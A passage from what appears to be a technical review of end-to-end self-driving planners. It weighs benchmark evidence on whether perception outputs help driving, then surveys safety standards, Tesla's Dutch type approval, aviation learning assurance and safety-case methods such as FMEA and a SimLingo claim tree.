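RAP scored far higher than the other planners on navhard but did worst by a wide margin in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator. Part of its low HUGSIM score may come from unfamiliar scenes rather than from acting in closed loop. Even so, someone choosing a planner by navhard score alone would have picked the one that did worst in the simulator.

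### Map accuracy and driving in the same network

Zhang and colleagues also directly tested whether better perception scores go with better driving. They used TransFuser, which learns to detect road users and to divide a bird's-eye map into seven classes, including road, vehicle and pedestrian. During training, they made its image features resemble those of a large pretrained vision network, which they then discarded. They did this with five such networks and scored both the map and the driving each time.

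Without pretrained features, the map's mean overlap with the truth was 36.4% and the driving score on navtest was 83.6. Features from SAM3 raised the overlap by half a point and the driving score to 89.0. Features from DINOv3 raised the overlap by three points, the most of the five feature sets, but had the lowest driving score of the five, 88.8. The five driving scores are too close to rank, but nearly all of the gain in driving came with almost no improvement in the map, and improving the map further did not improve driving.

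The map would fail a safety test anyway. The overlaps that Zhang and colleagues list for the other five classes already account for the whole 36.4% average, so the overlap for pedestrians must be close to zero. TransFuser's separate detection output may do better. An assessor who looked only at the driving score of 83.6 would not know that the map hardly ever marks a pedestrian correctly.

Perfect perception doesn't guarantee good driving either. On navhard, a rule-based planner given the true positions of everything scored 56.6 out of 100. In the follow-up scenes, it scored 90.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions, even though it knew where every vehicle was. Collisions also continued with Argus, the runtime check described earlier, when it received the simulator's true positions. Accurate checkpoints can rule out perception errors as the cause of a crash, but the planner can still choose an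 unsafe action.

### What developers pay for

The drawbacks of structure depend on how the system uses it. Training a network to produce an object list requires labels and extra training time, but if developers detach that output after training, it adds no computation or delay in the car. Keeping the output running while the car drives adds both. Making the planner rely on the list alone can also make driving worse, as PARA-Drive's much higher collision rate with decoded boxes suggests.

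*Drive-JEPA* (2026) calls mapping, detection and tracking computationally intensive and replaces them with lighter outputs: the probability that each proposed waypoint lies on the road and on the route, and the probability of a collision there. People can read these outputs too, but like Hydra-MDP's rule scores, they describe the consequences of a path rather than the objects around it.

### "Driving on Registers" and its rivals

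DrivoR, which Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Driving on Registers*, may be the strongest evidence that a planner can do without perception outputs. It has no bounding boxes, map or bird's-eye-view grid. An image network condenses each of four camera views into 16 learned vectors, for a total of 64. One part of the planner uses these vectors to generate 64 candidate paths, and another part scores the paths.

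The table compares DrivoR with planners that do learn perception outputs. All figures come from Kirby and colleagues and are camera-only results on the first version of NAVSIM.

| Planner | Readable outputs besides the path | Score |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Objects, map, predicted paths, occupancy | 83.4 |
| PARA-Drive | Much the same, computed in parallel | 84.0 |
| DiffusionDrive | Objects and a segmented map | 88.1 |
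| DrivoR | Six rule scores for each candidate path | 93.1 |
| Human driver | | 94.8 |

Other differences between the planners are large enough to explain the ten-point gap, so it doesn't show that structure lowers the score by that much. DrivoR starts from a pretrained vision network called DINOv2. When Kirby and colleagues used an older pretrained network instead, the score on their validation set fell from 90.0 to 87.5, and with no pretraining it fell to 70.1. With one candidate path instead of 64, it fell to 80.1. Nobody has measured how much of the gap remains when UniAD has the same pretrained network and set of candidate paths as DrivoR.

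DrivoR also has more structure than its design suggests. It predicts six scores: the five in NAVSIM's formula and one for driving direction. As with Hydra-MDP, a program with access to the other vehicles' positions supplies the correct scores during training. Labels of objects and roads therefore still shape the network, though it never has to reproduce them. When Kirby and colleagues trained the scorer to predict only the overall score, performance fell from 90.0 to 88.2. Hydra-MDP's version with separate scores had a similar advantage. In both cases the more readable design performed better, which is evidence against any general claim that readable outputs hurt performance.

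On the second version of NAVSIM, DrivoR scored 48.3 on navhard, just ahead of the 48.1 scored by the best rival without extra training data. Kirby and colleagues recalculated these results after an official correction to the scoring code and keep older results separate because they aren't comparable. They also found errors in HUGSIM's code, fixed them and reran every planner in their table. DrivoR then scored 35.7, against 23.7 for LTF, a camera-only version of TransFuser. DrivoR can drive in closed loop without perception outputs at least as well as a well-known older planner, but here too the planners use different image networks.

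### Removing the labels and keeping the rest

A fair test changes only the perception labels. Zhang and colleagues ran one with TransFuser by removing the training on detection and mapping while keeping the training recordings and the planner's design the same. They did this for the plain network and for each of the five sets of pretrained features. The scores are from navtest under the second version of NAVSIM.

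| Source of pretrained features | With perception training | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 82.6 | 1.0 |
| DVGT | 89.0 | 88.2 | 0.8 |
| VGGT | 89.3 | 87.6 | 1.7 |
| DA3 | 89.1 | 87.2 | 1.9 |
| DINOv3 | 88.8 | 89.1 | −0.3 |
| SAM3 | 89.0 | 86.4 | 2.6 |

Training on perception labels never lowered the score by more than 0.3 points and usually raised it by one or two. The average benefit with pretrained features was 1.3 points, slightly more than without them, so good features didn't make the labels redundant in general. But Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the best score hardly changes without perception training (89.3 against 89.1), so a developer who picks the right pretrained features can reasonably drop the labels. They don't report how much scores varied between repeated training runs, and a difference of one point could be chance.

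The sub-scores are a further reason for a safety assessor to want the labels. With pretrained features, the average mark for staying in the drivable area was 94.3 with perception training and 91.7 without. In the DINOv3 pair, where the overall scores are nearly equal, the marks were 94.4 and 90.9, so two planners with nearly the same total can evidently differ in how often they leave the road. It is odd that the total didn't fall along with the drivable-area mark, since a path off the road scores zero for its scene, and Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this.

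DiffusionDrive gives a similar result. With DINOv3 features and no perception training, it scored 92.3, against 91.3 to 91.9 for the versions with perception training. Zhang and colleagues present the 92.3 as a lead of 1.9 points over other recent planners. That lead is somewhat doubtful, because this version's progress score is 98.2, while the plain DiffusionDrive has 87.5 and all the rivals in the table have between 86 and 92. Progress may have been calculated differently for the older results, and a gap of that size adds about three points to the total under the benchmark's weights. The comparison with and without perception training is more reliable, since both versions have progress scores of about 98.

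Closed-loop ablations suggest the kind of label matters. *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains a network on a static map and on the relative risk of different places, and finds that each improves closed-loop driving. Teaching the network which of two places is riskier gave a driving score 3.4 points higher than teaching it absolute risk values. After also trying the usual semantic, depth and detection tasks, the paper concludes that the risk labels already give the planner a compact understanding of the scene. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) tests variants of its planner on merging and overtaking. A variant without information about the road's structure did well at merging but worse at overtaking, probably because it was too cautious around stationary obstacles, and a benchmark with few overtaking scenes would not have revealed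 this weakness.

In these controlled tests, learning readable outputs reduces driving quality little or not at all and sometimes improves it, as UniAD's ablations also suggested when the stages fed the planner. The tests provide much less evidence about the effect of making the planner depend on those outputs alone.

### Whether more data removes the benefit

Advocates of end-to-end learning expect intermediate labels to matter less as data grows. Mobileye's 2016 argument also implies that labels help most when examples are scarce. To test this, a developer would have to train the same network with and without the labels at several dataset sizes, and no published driving study seems to have done so.

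A study by Waymo, as Wang and colleagues summarise it, shows what such an experiment should look for. Within one family of networks, closed-loop failures fell with the computing power C used in training according to

η(C) = aC^b + K,

where b is negative and K is a floor that more training doesn't remove. Suppose networks with and without intermediate labels both follow this law with the same b. The difference between their failure rates is then

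(a₀ − a₁)C^b + (K₀ − K₁),

where the subscript 0 marks the network without labels. The first part shrinks as C grows. With b = −0.5, a hundredfold increase in computing power cuts it to a tenth. The second part stays for good. A single comparison at one size, like TransFuser's, can't separate the two, and for a safety case the floor is what matters. Wang and colleagues add that the relationship between open-loop loss and closed-loop failures breaks down between different architectures, so a developer can't borrow a rival's curve.

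DrivoR's navhard score rose from 48.3 to 52.3 with 65,000 additional synthetic scenes and to 54.6 with 134,000. But Kirby and colleagues didn't train a version with perception outputs on the same scenes, so it's unknown whether the additional data changes the benefit of those outputs. The additional scenes also came with example paths from a rule-based planner that receives the true positions, so structured knowledge entered the training that way too.

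### What public benchmarks can't settle

Navtest is large for a research benchmark, but its 12,146 four-second scenes amount to only 13.5 hours of driving. By the 3/n rule, a planner with a perfect record on it could still fail in as many as one in 4,000 such scenes. By the estimate quoted earlier, human drivers have one injury accident in about 50,000 hours. Differences of one or two points between research planners therefore reflect failures far more common than the ones a certifier worries about.

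Four seconds is also short. A car at 15 m/s covers 60 m in that time, so it could continue at full speed towards a vehicle stopped 100 m ahead without hitting it during the test. The planner would pass whether it was about to brake or had failed to detect the vehicle. Closed-loop tests last longer, but their traffic and images are simulated. Guan and colleagues warn that such tests alone can't show that results carry over to real roads, and they recommend using at least one benchmark of each kind. They also cite Fail2Drive, a benchmark that changes the conditions in matched pairs of scenes. Strong planners can do much worse when the conditions change, in ways that an average driving score hides.

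The planners in these comparisons are also small. TransFuser has 56 million parameters and DrivoR about 40 million, while the reduced version of Alpamayo that NVIDIA plans for cars will have about two billion. A larger network might learn the layout of the road without labels, or it might learn more shortcuts that only labels prevent. Waymo, Tesla and Wayve have the data to test this, but none of their deployed systems appears in these benchmark tables, and outside researchers can't retrain them with the readable outputs removed.

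## What standards and certifiers accept as evidence

A vehicle authority can't retrain a developer's network with the readable intermediate outputs removed, but it can withhold approval until the developer supplies enough evidence. None of the main frameworks for road vehicles requires an object list, or any other named checkpoint, inside a learned driving system, though several are easier to satisfy with one. Aviation regulators go further and expect every learned component to have a defined function.

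| Framework | Intermediate checkpoints | The deciding provision |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, functional safety | Rewarded | Engineers allocate safety requirements to elements and test each element |
| ISO 21448, hazards without a fault | Rewarded | Sensing, planning and actuation each have their own verification |
| ISO/PAS 8800, AI in road vehicles | Rewarded | Developers carry out safety analysis in every phase |
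| UL 4600, autonomous products | Neither required nor excluded | The developer chooses the argument and must support it |
| UN Regulation No. 185, automated driving | Neither required nor excluded | Safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service |
| European aviation guidance on machine learning | Required at the edge of each learned component | The component has a defined function and operating domain |

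### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. In a pipeline, engineers can allocate "report stopped vehicles at 30 m" to the detector and "start braking within 0.5 s" to planning and control. In a pure end-to-end policy, both requirements fall on the same network, and engineers cannot test the first because the network does not output detections. They can still test software units, but a unit in such a network may be a routine that multiplies matrices, which can work correctly even when the car drives into a stopped vehicle.

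ISO 21448 covers systems that cause harm while working as designed. For example, a camera network might miss a stopped vehicle against a low sun without any component failing. Developers look for the conditions that trigger such behaviour and test how the system performs in them. If the system produces a list of detected objects, they can count these misses directly, as well as failures to brake.

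ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to AI in vehicles. *HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues, 2025), a paper by NVIDIA engineers, reports that the standard requires safety analysis throughout development but offers only non-binding guidance on the techniques. It concludes that neither ISO/PAS 8800 nor the older standards have specific provisions for foundation models, the large general-purpose networks that some new driving systems are built on. A developer whose system has no readable intermediate stages still has to do the safety analysis, with little guidance on how to do it.

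UL 4600, an American standard, guides developers and assessors on what a safety case should address but does not prescribe a design. It also calls for indicators of whether the case's claims still hold on the road. A developer whose system outputs a list of detected objects could track how often the car misses stopped vehicles. A developer without such a list could track emergency braking, which would reveal perception problems later but would also reveal planning mistakes.

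### The UN regulation in December 2026

The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted its rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, but draft Regulation No. 185, which authorities would use for type approval, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned of the draft on 30 July. It will count as adopted unless "more than one-fifth of the Contracting Parties" object within six months, by late January 2027. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is a model that countries can write into their own law.

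Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, describes the approach as technology-neutral and performance-based. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the texts rely on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service more than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Sidley notes that the draft doesn't prescribe a single performance metric. A developer may therefore argue for safety from component tests, driving results or both, and whether the argument succeeds depends largely on how demanding the authority is.

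The rules do require one kind of readable record. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* says that vehicles must be able to record safety-relevant performance data. The value of this record after a crash will depend on which data the car stores. Speed and braking data alone would reveal much less than the log from the Tempe crash did.

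A guidance document meant to explain what evidence manufacturers should provide may add more detail, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The drafting group also anticipates at least two rounds of amendments to the rules, so an expectation about intermediate outputs could still be added.

### How Europe approved Tesla's system

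In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), with which the driver remains responsible. Tesla has since renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

The existing UN rule for such systems, Regulation No. 171, didn't allow everything Tesla wanted, so the company applied under Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, which permits exemptions for new technology that is at least as safe as the rules require. In its published submission, *Article 39*, Tesla says that its network's trajectory comes from "continuous probabilistic optimization" and is therefore incompatible with deterministic rules.

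Tesla requested five exemptions because the car's intended behaviour broke the rule. Two let the system start manoeuvres without asking the driver to hold the wheel, one on highways and one on other roads. The others let it start manoeuvres even after a warning about the driver's attention, corner harder, and in some traffic exceed the speed limit it has detected. An authority could measure cornering or speed in the same way for a modular pipeline, so the learned trajectory was less of an obstacle than Tesla suggests.

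The eight studies in Tesla's summary also measure the behaviour of cars and drivers, not the accuracy of intermediate outputs. In North America, Tesla reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on road type, than in its manually driven cars with active safety features. It acknowledges that these figures don't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation. In more than 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six European cities, Tesla reports no safety-critical events and a pass rate above 99%. For roundabouts, the pass rate was 98.9% across 6,974 tests, and readable outputs could help explain the 77 or so failures.

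When Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) questioned Tesla's American statistics, RDW replied that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics". In *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW describes more than 1,000 test runs of its own, over 3,000 hours of testing, and an independent review of Tesla's data and statistics. It also used data from 1.8 million km of driving with the system in Europe. At the American rate quoted earlier, human drivers would have fewer than one injury accident in that distance, so a useful comparison had to rely mainly on more common events.

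RDW doesn't mention testing any intermediate output in its public account. Its confidential file may include such a test, since the authority says it can't always publish commercially sensitive information. In *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*, the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, asked for the evidence behind RDW's conclusion, particularly proof of benefits beyond those of the crash-avoidance systems that EU law already requires.

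After approving the system, RDW said that continuous driver monitoring made it safer than other driver assistance systems, but in June it said only that the system was "at least as safe". Both statements depend on the monitored driver, so the approval, like Tesla's supervised mileage, is little evidence of how the network would drive alone.

Other countries objected mainly to speeding and to how the system handles inattentive drivers. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports that RDW has since approved a lower cap on how far the car may exceed the speed limit. In a 50 km/h zone, the maximum speed falls from 75 to 55 km/h. Assuming the same reaction time and braking as in the stopped-vehicle example, the stopping distance from those speeds falls from about 47 m to 27 m.

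The cap of 10% above the speed limit depends on a checkpoint, even though the network learned to drive as a whole, because the system has to detect the limit before it can calculate the cap. If it reads a 50 km/h limit as 70, the cap permits 77 km/h. An authority that wants to rely on the cap needs to know how often the detected limit is wrong, and it can test this without judging the rest of the driving.

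In early December 2026, EU-wide approval was still pending. A committee of member states may vote on 15 December, and Tesla needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the population, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*. Germany has said it will support approval. Reuters' *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level* (2026) reports that France, which had objected to the system as it stood, now also plans to vote in favour. If the committee rejects the request, the Dutch approval and the national approvals based on it would lapse after six months.

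### Why aviation starts with a defined function

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for the evidence that a trained model does its job. Its concept paper of March 2024 covers models that assist people or work alongside them. The developer writes requirements for the learned component, defines the conditions in which it will operate, shows that the data represent those conditions, and tests the trained model on separate data. EASA followed this with a first regulatory proposal in November 2025.

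The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE began work in 2019 on a joint process standard for machine learning, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It was still a draft in 2025. The drafts initially cover models that learn from labelled examples and finish learning before they enter service. A driving policy that is also trained with reinforcement learning, as Waymo's is, would fall outside that scope.

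Both efforts rely on defined functions because the traditional evidence is unavailable for trained networks. For conventional flight software, reviewers trace each requirement to the code that implements it. No line of code in a trained network corresponds to "report the position of the runway", so the evidence has to come from data and tests. Reviewers can judge whether a dataset is complete only if they know which inputs the component must handle.

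Suppose a runway detector's operating domain has four conditions, such as distance and sun angle, and engineers divide each into ten ranges, giving 10,000 combinations. By the 3/n rule, bounding the failure rate at 1% in every combination would require 300 independent test images per combination, all without an error, or three million images in total. With twelve conditions, there would be a trillion combinations. A narrow function keeps the amount of evidence needed manageable, as it did for ACAS Xu with its seven named inputs.

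An end-to-end driving policy could in principle count as one learned component that outputs a trajectory. Its operating domain would have to include every relevant combination of road, weather and traffic. A checkpoint would split that domain into visual conditions for perception and object arrangements for planning. As with the proofs for distilled planners, the split works only if no embeddings bypass the checkpoint.

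### Failure analysis inside an end-to-end network

Pitale and colleagues tried to adapt two established methods to networks that lack such divisions. Failure mode and effects analysis lists how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. Engineers give each failure a score from 1 to 10 for its severity S, how often it occurs, O, and how hard it is to detect, D. They then rank the failures by

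RPN = S × O × D,

the risk priority number. Fault tree analysis begins with an unsafe outcome, such as a collision, and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it.

Both methods assume separate parts with recognisable failures, but an end-to-end network would normally appear in a fault tree as a single box. *HySAFE-AI* instead treats each block of the network as a part. In its example, which combines two published research designs, an encoder compresses camera images into embeddings, later blocks refine these and predict the future scene, and a planner produces the trajectory. The analysis translates standard failure types into AI terms, so that "incorrect value", for instance, becomes a hallucinated pedestrian.

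In one entry, quantizing a block's activations creates phantom obstacles. This failure scores 9 for severity, 7 for occurrence and 4 for detection, which gives a risk priority number (RPN) of 252. Adding a monitor that estimates the network's uncertainty lowers the detection score to 1 and the RPN to 63.

These reductions are assumptions. The scores come from expert judgement, and in all eight examples the detection score falls to 1, the best possible value, without a test of the monitor. If the monitor lowered the detection score in the first example only to 3, the RPN would be 189. Some remedies are also listed under the wrong score. For example, training the network to tolerate lower precision should make errors rarer, but the table lists it as making them easier to detect.

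The method in *HySAFE-AI* requires access to the network's blocks and the connections between them, which Pitale and colleagues call architectural transparency. This access doesn't provide a checkpoint, because an assessor still can't read the embeddings. The example network can decode its predictions into video, where a phantom pedestrian would be visible, but the planner takes its input from the embeddings rather than the video. The method is useful for deciding where to look for failures, but it can't establish how often they happen.

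### One branch of a safety case for SimLingo

Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, divide the safety argument by driving situation instead. They use the example of SimLingo, a research model that drives from camera images, follows instructions in everyday language and comments on what it is doing. They first list what SimLingo should do and how each function could fail in nine situations, such as changing lanes, speeding up or reversing. They then build a tree of claims, splitting each claim into narrower ones until the developer can support the narrowest with evidence.

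Two of the main claims are that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones. The table breaks the first claim down to a specific situation, in which a passenger says "go faster" when the car is 30 m behind a stopped vehicle. The example and evidence are illustrative, while the broader claims and listed functions come from the paper.

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | Rests on |
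|---|---|---|
| SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use in the CARLA simulator | This branch and the others | Both |
| It rejects dangerous instructions | The claims below, repeated for each situation | Both |
| It doesn't speed up towards a stopped vehicle when told to | Simulated runs in which the car brakes despite the instruction | Behaviour |
| It processes the camera information properly | The scene it describes, compared with the simulator's true positions | Checkpoint |
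| Its commentary fits the situation | The text, compared with the same true positions | Checkpoint |

The behavioural claim matters most. The simulated runs would be evidence that the car rejects this instruction even without the two checkpoint claims. If we had only the checkpoint claims, SimLingo could still accelerate after describing the stopped vehicle correctly and writing that it refuses to go faster. The checkpoint claims mainly help diagnose failed runs.

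The claim about accepting safe instructions also matters, because a car that refused every instruction would pass all the tests for rejecting dangerous ones. If SimLingo accepts "go faster" on an empty road and rejects it behind a stopped vehicle, the assessor has evidence that the stopped vehicle caused the rejection, without having to inspect the network's internals.

The case study sets out the structure of an argument but reports no new driving tests. Its top claim applies only to the simulator, where SimLingo uses a camera and other road users behave randomly.

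### Whether rules should ask for inspectable parts

Delegates to the UN's working party on automated vehicles have long disagreed about how closely to regulate AI. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Russian expert argued that regulators should not write design requirements for AI because it is software and therefore a design feature. Canada's expert also preferred technology-neutral rules. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, calls the black-box approach "a critical methodology for safety" in its 2021 slides and recommends road tests, simulation and audits.

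The best reason for this position is that a mandatory checkpoint would write today's designs into law and might exclude a safer network. The checkpoint might also achieve little. For example, slides from ITU (2021), the UN's telecommunications agency, propose that all driving software convert its internal model of the world into one standard format, so that assessors could check every developer's object list against the same scenes. A developer could comply by attaching a side output that the planner ignores.

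GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records that France's expert stressed transparency and the ability to check that AI systems work properly. The British expert supported the general work on requirements and testing but said regulators must also consider AI's specific challenges. Their concern is that an authority that can only observe how the car drives will see few rare failures and must rely on the developer's claims about the rest.

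The Dutch approval partly supports this. RDW's own tests gave it independent evidence, but even 1,000 independent runs without a failure would only put an upper bound of 0.3% per run on the failure rate. To assess rarer failures, RDW needed Tesla's records. It checked how Tesla had collected them, which is better than relying on the company's assurances, but outsiders have to trust RDW's account of that check.

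Inspectable parts would have let RDW test detection on recordings, but it would also have needed access to the running software for intervention tests. With that access, it could also test the whole policy in its own simulated scenes. A technology-neutral rule could require every developer to provide such access and require intervention tests for any checkpoint that the safety case relies on. Developers could still choose how to design the network.
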